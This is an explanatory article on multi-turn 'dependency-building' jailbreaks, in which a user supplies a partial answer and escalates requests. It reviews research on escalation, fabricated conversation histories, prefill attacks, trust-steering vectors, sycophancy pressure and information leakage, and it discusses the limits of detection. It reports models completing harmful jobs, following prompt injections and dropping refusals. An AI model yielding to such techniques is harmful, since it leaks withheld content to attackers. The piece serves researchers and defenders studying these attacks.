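# Dependency-building attacks on language models: supplied information, escalating requests and how to detect them

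## What a dependency-building attack is

A dependency-building attack is a way of getting a chatbot to provide something it should withhold. The attacker supplies part of the answer, such as a few facts, a half-finished draft or a list with gaps, and the model corrects or completes it. The attacker then builds the next request on the reply, moving step by step towards what the model should withhold. The name is only a description of this combination. A literature search in December 2026 found no study that uses the name, and researchers have mostly studied the parts of the attack separately.

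### How a chat model produces a reply

A chat model is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model carries nothing over from one reply to the next. OpenAI tells developers that each request is "independent and stateless", so to keep a conversation going, the developer's application or the company's servers must send the model the earlier messages along with the new one. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same cycle for the Claude models, in which the input at each turn contains all the previous conversation plus the current message, and the reply becomes part of the next input.

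The context window is the total amount of text a model can draw on for a reply, up to a million tokens on several current Claude models. It holds the conversation, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and any documents the user attaches. The model processes all of this text again for each reply until the conversation outgrows the window. The service may then summarise the early part, and some chat interfaces drop the oldest text.

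Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks that take more than one turn, put this into a compact notation. At turn t the user sends a message q_t. The model V produces a reply r_t from that message and the history H_(t-1), and the pair joins the history:

r_t ~ V( · | q_t, H_(t-1)), and H_t = H_(t-1) ∪ {(q_t, r_t)}

The tilde means the reply is a random draw, so the same history can yield different replies. H_0 holds the system prompt, if there is one. The second half of the line matters most here because it makes the model's first reply part of the input to its second. A user who gets the model to write something has therefore changed what the model reads for the rest of the session.

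### Refusal and jailbreaks

After a language model's initial training, its developer usually gives it safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, a behavior called refusal. Safety training mostly leaves the model's knowledge intact and teaches it when to withhold that knowledge. Some researchers have tried to remove the knowledge itself, a technique known as machine unlearning, but this can be defeated too. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues report that experienced human testers recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 biosecurity questions from an unlearned model. Operators also add their own prohibitions through the system prompt.

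A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets a model to produce what its training or instructions forbid. *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking more narrowly, as malicious manipulation that gets around a chatbot's safety guardrails. Early examples were mostly single prompts, but *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes a model's training giving way "through a conversation". In the study by Li, Han and colleagues, human testers succeeded on between 51.7% and 87.9% of 240 harmful requests, depending on which of four defences they faced, and about 92% of their successes took more than one turn. Automated single-turn attacks did much worse against the same defences. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra turns, since the humans also had their own ingenuity and up to half an hour per attempt.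 But it does point to a plausible weakness in refusal training, which developers often do on short, single-turn conversations.

In the survey's notation, a human or machine judge scores each output against the attacker's target T, and the attack succeeds at the first turn where the score reaches a threshold. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, had GPT-4 rate harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a jailbreak. A rule that strict can miss what *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026) calls para-jailbreaking, where the model reveals harmful information without directly answering the harmful question. A model can easily reveal information this way when it corrects somebody else's draft.

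### Three conditions and a secret sauce

Suppose a cooking contest runs an assistant for its contestants. The organisers have put last year's winning sauce recipe in the system prompt so that the assistant can spot entries that copy it, and have told it to keep the recipe secret. A user who wants the recipe starts with a general question about tomato sauces, then pastes in a list of five ingredients and asks whether any of them looks wrong. The assistant removes the cream and suggests anchovy. The user sends back the corrected list and asks what is still missing, and finally asks how much of each ingredient would serve four people.

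That conversation is a dependency-building attack because it meets three conditions:

- **A forbidden goal.** The user is after something that the model's training or instructions forbid it to give.
- **Supplied material.** The user puts facts, a draft or a partial answer into the conversation, and the model's replies build on it.
- **Movement towards the goal.** Later requests lie closer to the forbidden thing than earlier ones.

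All three conditions have to hold. The attack doesn't have to succeed, but some building has to take place. If the assistant declines to comment on the list at all, the user has only attempted the attack. When the contest's assistant fails depends on what the judge counts as a jailbreak. The jailbreak comes at the fourth turn if the target is the full recipe with quantities, but at the second if any secret ingredient counts, because the assistant discloses the anchovy there in a reply that looks like ordinary kitchen advice.

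The conversation history shows the supplied material and how the requests changed, but it contains at most some evidence of the user's goal.

### Why the name is not in the literature

The nearest match to a dependency-building attack is "Creating Dependency", number 38 of the 40 persuasion techniques that Zeng and colleagues drew from social science. They list it under social sabotage, alongside rumours and discouragement. Foot-in-the-door, which starts from a small request, is number 8, under commitment. The researchers tested each technique alone, in a single message. When they tried the whole list against one model, they opened a new session after every failure, so no conversation history built up.

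Other papers use "dependency" in different senses. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) uses "Creating Dependency" for a persuader who offers limited resources or emotional support until the other person finds it hard to choose independently. The persuader there is the model and the target is a human, the reverse of the attacks described here. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) uses "Dependency Steering" for an attack in which someone tampers with a coding agent's instruction files to influence which outside software packages it picks.

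Existing studies describe supplied information and escalating requests under separate headings. Li, Han and colleagues sorted their testers' tactics into seven kinds. One is "Echoing", asking the model to confirm or expand on a harmful statement in the prompt, and another is "Hidden Intention Streamline", a series of harmless-looking turns that add up to a harmful request. The testers had to file each jailbreak under its dominant tactic, so a conversation that used both would appear in the data under only one. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), which ran scams against AI agents, also treats escalation and supplied information as two different problems. In one failure pattern, the scammer asks for a ¥50 registration fee and works up to ¥3,000 or more, while the agent judges each payment separately. In another, the agent checks the story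 with a family member who is secretly an accomplice, gets a false confirmation, and goes ahead with more confidence.

### Cases at the edge

Plain persistence falls outside the definition, though it is still harmful. A user who asks for the sauce recipe, is refused, and rewords the request twenty times has a forbidden goal but has supplied no material, and the twentieth request is no closer to the recipe than the first. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed some conversations to 101 turns and found that models that had refused at first became substantially more likely to comply when an adversarial user kept going. Any experiment on dependency-building therefore needs a persistence condition for comparison, or researchers will credit the supplied material with an effect that persistence alone could have produced.

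In a many-shot jailbreak, as The Hacker News' *Echo Chamber Jailbreak Tricks LLMs* (2025) explains it, the attacker fills the context window with questions and answers in which a model misbehaves, then adds the real question and lets the model continue the pattern. The attacker supplies a lot of material but makes only one real request, so the requests don't escalate. The model also hasn't built on its own earlier answers, because the attacker wrote them. This is easy with developer access, which lets whoever sends the conversation history write both sides of it. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues exclude single prompts with fabricated dialogues from their survey, and the definition here excludes them too.

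**Instructions hidden in a document.** Suppose a contestant uploads a cookbook containing a hidden line that tells the assistant to print the secret recipe. Researchers call this prompt injection. The line enters the same context window as everything else, but it gives the model an order to follow, whereas a dependency-building attack supplies a draft to improve, such as a partial ingredient list. The contestant also may not know the line is there. This is not a dependency-building attack unless the user planted the document and then escalates from it.

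**A task split across sessions.** This case is harder to classify. A user could ask about the vegetables in one session, the seasoning in another and the quantities in a third, then combine the answers themselves. Each session has its own history, so the model never builds on its earlier answers, and no single session has to escalate. But if the user pastes the first session's answer into the second as a new partial list, the model does build on its earlier answer. It seems reasonable to count only this second version as a dependency-building attack. A conversation that someone closes and reopens the next day is still one session if the service restores the old history.

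**The honest expert.** A professional cook is developing her own tomato sauce and has never heard of the secret recipe. She gives the contest's assistant her half-finished list, asks what is wrong with it, takes the advice, asks what is missing, and then asks for quantities. Her messages could match the attacker's word for word. She supplies material and her requests move in the same direction. She lacks only the forbidden goal, the one condition not recorded in the history.

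This sets a hard limit on detection. If two conversations have the same history, a monitor that computes its verdict from the history alone must give both the same verdict, so it either flags the cook or lets the attacker through. Real conversations seldom match exactly, and a detector can use small differences between them, but there are fewer differences when an attacker keeps closer to how experts talk.

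Dependency-building attacks can be hard to distinguish from legitimate conversations. *TRACE* (2026) gives a model defensive instructions to review the whole conversation before each reply and decline if the turns together are steering towards harm, but not to over-refuse when the conversation is "genuinely benign". The warning signs in these instructions include authority claims and incremental requests, which also appear when an expert mentions her job and works through a problem in stages.

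The contest organisers can avoid this problem because their recipe is secret from everybody. The assistant can withhold it from the honest cook too, which makes the assistant a little less useful to her but means it never has to guess what anyone intends. This works wherever the content is off limits to all users, but not for a computer security question that a defender needs answered and an intruder should not have answered. In that case, the monitor has to use information from outside the conversation, such as who the user is, or accept that it will flag some defenders and miss some intruders.

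### Where it sits among multi-turn jailbreaks

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues collected 45 multi-turn jailbreaking methods in a search up to August 2026 and sorted them into four categories by how the attacker organises the harmful intent. Each category is shown here as it would look in the recipe case.

| Category | What the attacker organises | In the recipe case |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | The content of the requests, so that earlier turns make later ones look reasonable | General chat, then the list, then corrections, then quantities |
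| Strategy refinement | The plan of attack, fixed in advance or revised in the light of the replies | After a refusal, the user switches from asking about ingredients to asking about cooking steps |
| Trajectory branching | Several related conversations whose results guide one another | The user tries three different starting lists and pursues the one that drew the most corrections |
| Session splitting | Pieces of the goal, spread over isolated sessions | Vegetables, seasoning and quantities in separate sessions |

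A method can belong to more than one category. Assigning categories takes judgement. Two reviewers working independently agreed on 40 of the 45 methods and settled the other five by discussion.

Dependency-building is mainly a form of dialogue escalation. The survey's description of that category fits the sauce conversation well, since the request for quantities gains some apparent legitimacy from the corrected list before it. An attacker who changes course after a refusal is also refining a strategy, and one who pastes answers from one session into another is partly using session splitting. The classification matters to defenders because it affects how much of the traffic they need to monitor.

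The classification does not record where the material came from. Two escalating conversations get the same label whether the user supplied the ingredient list or coaxed it out of the model one item at a time. Besides the four categories, the survey records attributes such as tool use, memory and human participation, but not whether the user supplied part of the answer. It therefore does not show how many of its 45 methods are dependency-building attacks. Its experiments compare escalation with repetition and with shuffled requests, and do not test what the supplied material adds.

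## What it means for a model to rely on its user

In the sauce conversation, the assistant depends on the user very little, although the name "dependency-building" suggests that a model comes to need something from its user. The recipe is already in the system prompt, so the assistant can correct the user's list without relying on anything in it. It only has to take the user's word for the purpose of the list, which the user says is a draft of their own sauce.

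A model relies on its user when it acts on a claim or material from the user that it cannot check. This definition adapts one from management research, where Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust between people as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. *TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. An assistant that acts on a claim it cannot check accepts vulnerability in the sense that its reply will be wrong or harmful if the claim is mistaken or deceptive. *TRUSTMI* uses the term to describe what the assistant does and makes no claim about what it experiences.

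Mayer and his co-authors separate the decision to trust from the judgement that somebody is trustworthy, which rests on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the matter at hand, benevolence is meaning well, and integrity is keeping to acceptable principles. A contestant who mentions twenty years in professional kitchens gives evidence of ability, while one whose story about the list changes between messages gives evidence against integrity. The attacker in the sauce conversation mainly needs the assistant to misjudge benevolence, since a user can supply an accurate list of ingredients and still be after the secret recipe. Some evidence suggests that these qualities affect models much as they affect people. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, varied them in descriptions of people who wanted something from a model, such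 as a loan, and the models' decisions resembled human ones.

Perceived reliance is weaker than reliance. It means that, within a conversation, the model's work appears to depend on what the user supplied, whether or not it does. By the fourth turn, the sauce conversation looks like a joint project built on the user's list, although the assistant could have written the whole recipe in the first.

### Sycophancy, refusal and pleas for help

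A model can avoid relying on a user's information without refusing to help. Suppose a contestant in a cooking competition says her sauce takes forty minutes by her own timing, and asks when to start cooking for a six o'clock tasting. An assistant that answers "twenty past five" relies on her figure. One that suggests starting at five, in case the sauce takes longer, gives her a usable answer without relying on it.

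Sycophancy is pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. If the contestant had pasted in a method that plainly takes two hours, praising her forty-minute plan would have been sycophantic, because the assistant would have had the evidence to disagree. Reliance, by contrast, concerns claims the assistant cannot check.

A user may also claim to depend on the model, for instance by writing that nobody else will help and that a refusal would be a betrayal. This is the reverse of the model relying on its user. The plea pressures the model to help but gives it no material to build on.

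Models also let false assumptions pass that they could have caught. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that language models often failed to notice or correct mistaken premises in questions about cancer. In *Accommodation and epistemic vigilance*, Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) explain such failures with two ideas from the study of human conversation. Accommodation is accepting an unstated assumption so that the conversation can go on. Somebody who hears "my sister's restaurant has closed" doesn't normally ask whether the speaker has a sister. Epistemic vigilance is the opposing habit of weighing whether a source deserves belief. According to Lasnier and colleagues, the work by Cheng and colleagues shows that accommodation also varies with how the user presents the assumption.

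This matters for supplied material because a draft also contains assumptions. A list of ingredients with a gap, for example, presupposes that filling the gap is allowed. *Cancer-Myth* did not test whether models accept assumptions about permission as readily as assumptions about medicine.

### Turning reliance up and down from inside

Lasnier and colleagues looked for a basis for reliance inside the model that they could manipulate. They had Claude Opus 5 write 2,000 short conversations, each with two possible final replies. Both replies do what the user asked, but only one depends on the user's unverified word. In one conversation, the assistant has given 13 Nm as the tightening torque for some engine bolts, and the user objects that the manufacturer has sent an update changing it to 18. The trusting reply accepts 18, while the distrustful one says to use 18 if the updated sheet confirms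 it and otherwise stay with 13.

The conversations cover nine kinds of situation, three each for ability, benevolence and integrity. Two resemble parts of a dependency-building attack. In one, the user supplies a log, a summary or a set of figures, and the model has to build its answer on it. In the other, the user's account shifts between turns, for example from a hypothetical question to a request for concrete steps. The main results pool all nine, so they don't isolate the change in reliance on supplied material.

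As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers left the model's weights alone and learned one vector v for each layer ℓ, which they could add to the activations h at a chosen strength α:

h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + α · v_ℓ

To find the vectors, they compared how adding or subtracting them changed the probability of the two replies. Write r_T for the trusting reply to a conversation q, r_D for the distrustful one, π_0 for the untouched model's probabilities, and π_d for the probabilities with the vectors added (d = +1) or subtracted (d = −1). The quantity of interest is

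m_d = log[π_d(r_T | q) / π_0(r_T | q)] − log[π_d(r_D | q) / π_0(r_D | q)]

Training raises m_d when d is +1 and lowers it when d is −1, so that adding the vectors favours the trusting reply and subtracting them favours the other reply. This worked in both directions on 200 conversations held back from training, for all six open models tested, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The judge was another language model, which agreed with human raters on 78.3% of 60 sampled comparisons.

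The team then moved to tests where misplaced reliance does damage. AgentHarm asks an AI agent to carry out harmful jobs of several steps and scores how much of each job it completes. AgentDojo gives the agent a harmless job but plants a prompt injection in the output of one of its tools. The researchers applied the vectors to every user message and every tool output. The two models with the largest drops gave these results:

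| Measure | Trust lowered (α = −2) | Unchanged | Trust raised (α = +2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, score on harmful jobs | 11.2% | 25.5% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, harmful jobs refused | 70.1% | 44.9% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, score on matching harmless jobs | 35.0% | 44.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, successful prompt injections | 7.1% | 33.6% | 37.4% |

Lowering trust had a much smaller effect on harmful jobs in other models. Llama-3.1-8B's score on them fell only from 45.4% to 41.9%. It could also severely reduce usefulness, and OLMo-3-7B's score on harmless jobs fell from 30.3% to 7.2%. At half the strength, most models lost little usefulness, but the protection was mostly slight too.

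All of the protection against prompt injection came from lowering the model's reliance on tool outputs, which contained the malicious instruction. When the researchers applied the vectors only to user messages, injections succeeded at least as often as before, and on Qwen3.5-9B the success rate rose from 14.3% to 21.2%. They suggest that a model that relies less on its user may rely more on its tools. The vectors seem to control reliance on whichever source they are applied to, so the researchers propose setting trust separately for each source.

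The trust vectors seem to capture reliance rather than refusal or sycophancy under another name, and the better evidence for this comes from comparing their effects. Pushing along the sycophancy direction changed most safety scores by less than five points, whereas the trust vectors raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate of harmful actions in simulated insider-threat scenarios from 1.7% to 33.7%. The angles between the vectors are weaker evidence. In three of the smaller models, the trust vectors were almost at right angles to directions that earlier researchers had linked to refusal and to sycophancy, with an average cosine similarity below 0.02 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one). But the team also learned a second set of trust vectors, to apply while the model writes its reply, and the two sets are nearly at right angles to each other even though both change how trusting the replies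 are.

Reliance and refusal are still connected. Raising trust nearly eliminated refusals in Llama-3.1-70B, even though none of the replies in the training pairs was a refusal. If a conversation could have the same effect, an attacker could use it to suppress refusals without mentioning the forbidden request.

The experimenters in *TRUSTMI* changed the model's activations directly, which requires access to the model's internals that users of a hosted chatbot don't have. They did not measure whether anything a user types, over one turn or many, shifts the activations along the same direction, so the paper gives no evidence that a conversation can do this.

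### Small talk before an argument

The closest evidence about conversation itself comes from an experiment in which models talked to each other. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) recorded the default answers of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 to 434 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, and 1,225 questions about which of two political figures had done more good. A second copy of the same model then wrote one message arguing for the opposite answer, and the first copy reflected on the argument and answered the question again.

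The baseline runs began with the argument. In others, the two copies first exchanged three messages each of friendly small talk unrelated to the question. The wording of the argument was identical, so any difference had to come from what came before it.

Even without small talk, the models changed their answers on 36.3% to 77.6% of the contested questions, depending on the model. Small talk raised that rate by 15.5 to 18.1 percentage points, averaged over the three models, and raised the rate on the political figures by 5.4 to 9.9 points. These ranges cover eight styles of small talk, including humour, compliments and offers of help, and the style made little difference. When a system prompt also cast the model as the other's mentee, the increase on contested questions reached 25.4 points.

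Three details in the results that Buyl and colleagues published in 2026 make it doubtful that rapport builds trust and trust makes a model give in.

The baseline had no earlier conversation. A fairer comparison would put three neutral exchanges before the argument to test whether any preceding text has the same effect.

The team also wrote six scripts and inserted them as though the conversations had taken place. Three show an established relationship (creative partners, gaming friends, and a therapist with a returning client), and three show strangers making polite conversation. The strangers' scripts added 15.6 to 16.1 points on contested questions and the others only 9.3 to 11.5, the opposite of what one would expect if trust caused the effect. Six scripts are too few to settle much, but in the strangers' scripts the model also talks about balanced views and different perspectives, which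 may have made a change of mind the natural way to continue.

The researchers also gave the models a standard questionnaire about trust in a partner. The conditions that raised trust scores were mostly not the ones that made the models easier to persuade (rank correlations ranged from −0.34 to 0.13), so a developer can't find out whether a model has become easier to persuade by asking it about trust.

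None of the questions was forbidden either, so a model that changed its answer about the moon broke no rule. Buyl and colleagues leave jailbreaking to future work, and experiments on reciprocity and commitment bear on it more directly. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) had models play *Werewolf*, a party game of hidden roles, against each other and found "uncritical credulity toward trusted speakers". It gives the example of someone exploiting this by first establishing trust with an agent and then feeding it misleading content. A dependency-building attack follows a similar order, although the speakers in the game were all models.

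### Does a less sycophantic model refuse more?

A plea of dependence might work by exploiting a model's tendency to please. If so, reducing sycophancy should strengthen refusal. Wang, Zou and Wu tested this on three open Qwen3.5 models in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features, to find the feature most strongly associated with sycophantic answers. They then trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones while adding that feature to its activations. Supplying the feature this way is meant to leave less sycophancy for the weights to learn. They stopped adding the feature before testing the models.

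In the largest model, ordinary training on sycophantic answers produced 345 sycophantic replies to 400 test prompts. Training on the same answers with the added feature produced 131, or 62% fewer. Both figures come from models trained on sycophantic answers, so the 62% isn't a reduction from the original model's level. Refusals of plainly harmful requests rose only from 237 to 242 out of 296, an increase of 2.1%. In the smallest model, sycophancy also fell steeply, but so did refusals.

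The results changed when the researchers added pressure. They gave each harmful request an instruction to answer directly and a short passage containing praise, an appeal to trust the user, a claim of dependence or an expression of disappointment. The table shows refusals out of 296, without and with the added passage. For the last column, the researchers added the feature at higher strengths than for the 62% result.

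| Model | Before training | After ordinary sycophantic training | After training with the added feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 124 / 193 | 124 / 170 | 224 / 222 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 258 / 269 | 232 / 194 | 227 / 237 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 263 / 272 | 238 / 190 | 254 / 268 |

After sycophantic training, the largest model refused 82 fewer times under pressure, and adding the feature restored 78 of those refusals, about 95%. The 9B model regained a little over half of its loss. These results fit the idea that pressure works through sycophancy, but Wang and colleagues describe the revised recipes as exploratory. The dose also clearly matters, since the smallest model gave fewer direct refusals at one dose and 100 more at a stronger one.

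The first column, which the paper underemphasizes, shows that before any sycophantic training, all three models refused more often with the pressure than without it. The emotional pleas may have made the requests look more suspicious. Pressure lowered refusals more than slightly only in the two larger models, and only after ordinary sycophantic training.

The study provides little evidence about dependence specifically. Each request received only one of the four passages, and the study does not report separate results for the claim of dependence. Every test was also a single message with no history, so dependence had no time to build up.

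### A state of the model or a property of the text?

A chat doesn't alter the model's weights, unlike the training that Wang, Zou and Wu carried out. The model works from its conversation history afresh at each reply, so any "dependence" that has built up by the tenth turn has to come from the text in that history rather than from a lasting state in the model.

The conversation history can still make a model's internal state at the tenth turn very different from its state at the first. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked directions in the activations that correspond to whether a statement is factual. Over a conversation, information that the model had represented as factual could become represented as non-factual, and vice versa, while the representations of generic facts unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed the same.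 Replaying a script written by a different model produced similar changes. The prewritten small talk also made models easier to persuade, even though they had never had those conversations.

A model's dependence on its user, if it exists, is probably better understood as a property of the conversation's text. It would last as long as the relevant messages stayed in the context window, weaken or vanish when the service dropped them, and return if the user pasted them into a new session.

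Nobody has yet shown that supplied material makes a model depend on its user. One test would use the trust vectors from *TRUSTMI* to measure the model's activations, rather than change them, at each turn while a user supplies a list and builds on the corrections. The same measurements would be needed in conversations of equal length where the user only chats or only repeats a refused request. If the measured values rose just as much in those, the increase would reflect the length of the conversation rather than dependence on the user.

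## Partial answers supplied by the attacker

Material supplied by the user changes the assistant's task, whether or not it also makes the assistant rely on the user. A contestant who asks the cooking contest's assistant for the secret recipe wants it to produce an answer, while one who pastes in five ingredients may want it to complete, correct or confirm the list. The assistant can reveal the recipe in any of these cases, but only the first contestant explicitly asks for it.

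In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the task matters when a user openly supplies harmful text. They had an uncensored model write 1,357 harmful passages and paired each with nine tasks that break no rules on their own. For six of the tasks, the table shows how often an automatic classifier judged the output harmful, averaged over nine models.

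| Task | Main source of the content | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the passage | The user's passage | 51.2% |
| Summarise it | The user's passage | 40.0% |
| Polish it | The user's passage | 31.9% |
| Explain it | Both | 35.2% |
| Extend it | Both | 26.8% |
| Write posts on its topic | The model's own knowledge | 7.1% |

Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5.2 produced harmful text in 35.5% of all cases, against 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

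Part of this pattern is automatic, because a faithful translation of a harmful passage is harmful, while posts on the same topic can be harmless even if the model never refuses. Refusal rates therefore can't be inferred from these figures. The harmful outputs are also less useful to an attacker than they look, because the tasks that most often produced them were mostly the ones that added least to the user's text. Polishing and extending are the tasks most like correcting and completing a draft. Even when the models extended a passage, their harmful outputs scored 4.8 out of 5 for how closely they stuck to the user's text.

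### Why refusal might weaken

One possible reason models comply is that the sensitive content is already in the conversation, so they have less to withhold. Developers sometimes accept this reasoning. The Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior, has a category of restricted content that includes dangerous information. The February 2025 version let models transform such content when the user supplied it, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. A model that edits a dangerous passage may therefore be following its rules. In other cases, the model may not check whether the passage is harmful. When Chu and colleagues told models to check a hateful passage for safety before translating it, harmful outputs fell substantially.

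The remaining request may also look small, since "What's missing?" is an ordinary question about one ingredient and doesn't mention a secret recipe. A model that gives most weight to the latest message could fail to account for the recipe its answer would complete.

The third possible reason is that language models tend to continue the pattern in front of them. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested an extreme case in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. They tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Every model was vulnerable, and success rates often passed 95% when the attacker could try all the openings. Safety training often teaches a model to start its reply to a harmful request with a refusal,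 so a reply that has already started agreeably is past the point where refusal was most likely. A half-finished list in a user's message probably has a weaker effect, since the model still writes its own first words.

Reciprocity, the tendency to return a favour, is another candidate, which researchers have tested separately.

### How much a confirmation gives away

Suppose the user has narrowed the secret ingredient down to eight candidates, all equally likely. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, start from a standard measure of what an attacker learns, which compares the attacker's belief in the correct answer before and after the conversation:

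information gained = log2(p_after / p_before)

The unit is the bit, which is what a user learns from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. One guess can then give these results:

| The assistant's reply | Belief in the right ingredient | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms a right guess | From 1/8 to 1 | log2(8) = 3 bits |
| Rejects a wrong guess | From 1/8 to 1/7 | log2(8/7) ≈ 0.19 bits |
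| Corrects a wrong guess by naming the ingredient | From 1/8 to 1 | log2(8) = 3 bits |
| Approves every guess | Stays at 1/8 | 0 bits |

If the assistant only says yes or no, a blind guess among eight equally likely answers gives the attacker about 0.54 bits on average (1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19). If it corrects mistakes, every guess gives the full 3 bits, including the wrong ones. This is the attacker's best reason to ask for corrections, because they can get the whole answer without knowing anything.

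Rejections also add up. Seven wrong guesses leave one candidate, and the seven small gains in information sum to exactly 3 bits. If the assistant rejects wrong guesses but declines to comment on the right one, declining confirms that guess. To reveal nothing, it has to decline in both cases.

These figures assume that the assistant knows the answer, as the contest's assistant does, and reports it truthfully. If an assistant judged guesses correctly only nine times in ten, its "yes" would raise the user's confidence in a guess from 12.5% to about 56%, a gain of 2.2 bits. An assistant so sycophantic that it praised every list would unintentionally protect the secret, because it would respond the same way to right and wrong guesses.

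Glukhov and colleagues point out that the simple measure scores a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% the same as a rise from 10% to 90%, although the attacker in the second case ends up far more dangerous. They therefore multiply the score by the attacker's final belief. On this scale, the confirmation still scores 3 bits, but the single rejection drops to about 0.03 bits.

They used the adjusted measure to score an attack that breaks a dangerous multiple-choice question into smaller, harmless-looking ones. The attack extracted 1.5 to 2.4 times as much information as an automated jailbreak, but one of the four differences could easily have been due to chance. It shows how replies that look acceptable one at a time can add up to a forbidden answer, although it did not offer the model a draft.

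The average leak per reply also limits how fast an attacker can work. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) shows that an attacker who accepts an error rate of ε needs at least log(1/ε)/I queries, where I is the average information leaked by each one. Halving the leak doubles that minimum. In the paper's experiments, attacks took about a thousand queries when the model showed only its answer, but a few dozen when it also showed its full reasoning. An assistant that explains why cream doesn't belong in the sauce may give away more than one that just says no.

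### When an answer adds nothing

A reply arguably adds nothing if it leaves the user no closer to the forbidden goal. This is harder to check than to define, because a judge has to decide what to compare the reply with.

One option is to compare the response with the prompt. A judging rubric in *Red-TTT* (2026) counts content as useful only if it provides information beyond what is already in the prompt. This sensibly excludes an assistant that repeats the user's list back. But a judge that looks only for new ingredients would miss a reply like "yes, that's right", which adds no ingredient but can still convey 3 bits of information.

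Glukhov and colleagues instead measure marginal risk, the difference between how well the attacker performs with the model and how well they could have performed without it. By this standard, confirming something the user was unsure of adds risk, but giving the complete recipe to a user who already had it adds none. However, a conversation rarely reveals what the user already knew. A confident list of ingredients could be copied from the recipe or guessed.

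A reply that adds nothing for its user can still matter to other people. Translating a harmful passage gives the person who supplied it no new facts, but it lets people who can't read the original language understand the passage.

### Fabricated earlier replies

The most detailed evidence on supplied material comes from experiments that disguise it as something the model has already written. In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) used an uncensored model to reword a harmful question so that it looked more legitimate, and to write a reply. They put both into the target model's conversation history, as though it had written the reply, and then sent a follow-up request. The fabricated reply was either a complete answer, with a follow-up asking for something different, or an outline, with a follow-up asking for the missing detail.

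The team tested eight models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and counted only replies that received the judge's highest harm score. These are the average success rates for a single attempt:

| What the model received | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reworded question, full answer, follow-up | 78.8% |
| Reworded question, outline, follow-up | 73.3% |
| Reworded question alone | 48.5% |
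| Original question, full answer, follow-up | 57.2% |
| Original question, outline, follow-up | 29.9% |
| Reworded question, bare agreement to help, follow-up | 40.5% |

With up to three attempts per request, the full-answer version reached 94.8% and the outline version 89.1%.

Adding a fabricated answer and a follow-up raised success by 25 to 30 points over the reworded question alone. The two were added together, so the follow-up may account for some of the increase. But a fabricated reply that merely agreed to help did worse than no reply, which suggests that the content matters and not just the appearance of having agreed. The outline was much less effective when the history contained the original harmful question, so a partial answer apparently doesn't compensate for an obvious goal.

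It is less clear how much the attacker gained. The judge was given the harmful question and the final reply but not the fabricated reply, so it could not identify which parts were new. The final replies shared little wording with the fabricated text, although Miao and colleagues caution that different wording isn't necessarily new substance. In the full-answer version, the attacker's own model had already written a complete harmful answer, so the added risk could be small. The outline version is closer to the case of an attacker who lacks the details.

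*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for fabricated dialogues. Its program wrote a dialogue, scored the target model's reply, and used the better-scoring attempts as examples for the next one, with up to 100 attempts per request. It got nearly complete harmful instructions from three open models on all 50 HarmBench requests tested, and from a fourth, gpt-oss-120b, on 90% of them. The researchers then replayed 40 of the most successful dialogues, unchanged, against closed models. The dialogues worked 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. So a model can read the conversation history and still resist most of these dialogues.

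The two studies differ on whether the material has to look like a conversation. In *ContextualJailbreak*, fabricated dialogues succeeded 97.5% of the time, the same text in a single user message 73.5%, and the final request alone 37.5%. At the highest level of harm, the figures were 90%, 29% and 9%. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that the conversational structure makes the attack work. However, their search had selected these texts because they worked as dialogues, which put the single-message copies at a disadvantage. *Response Attack* did no such search, and putting everything into one plain message lowered its success rate by only about four points.

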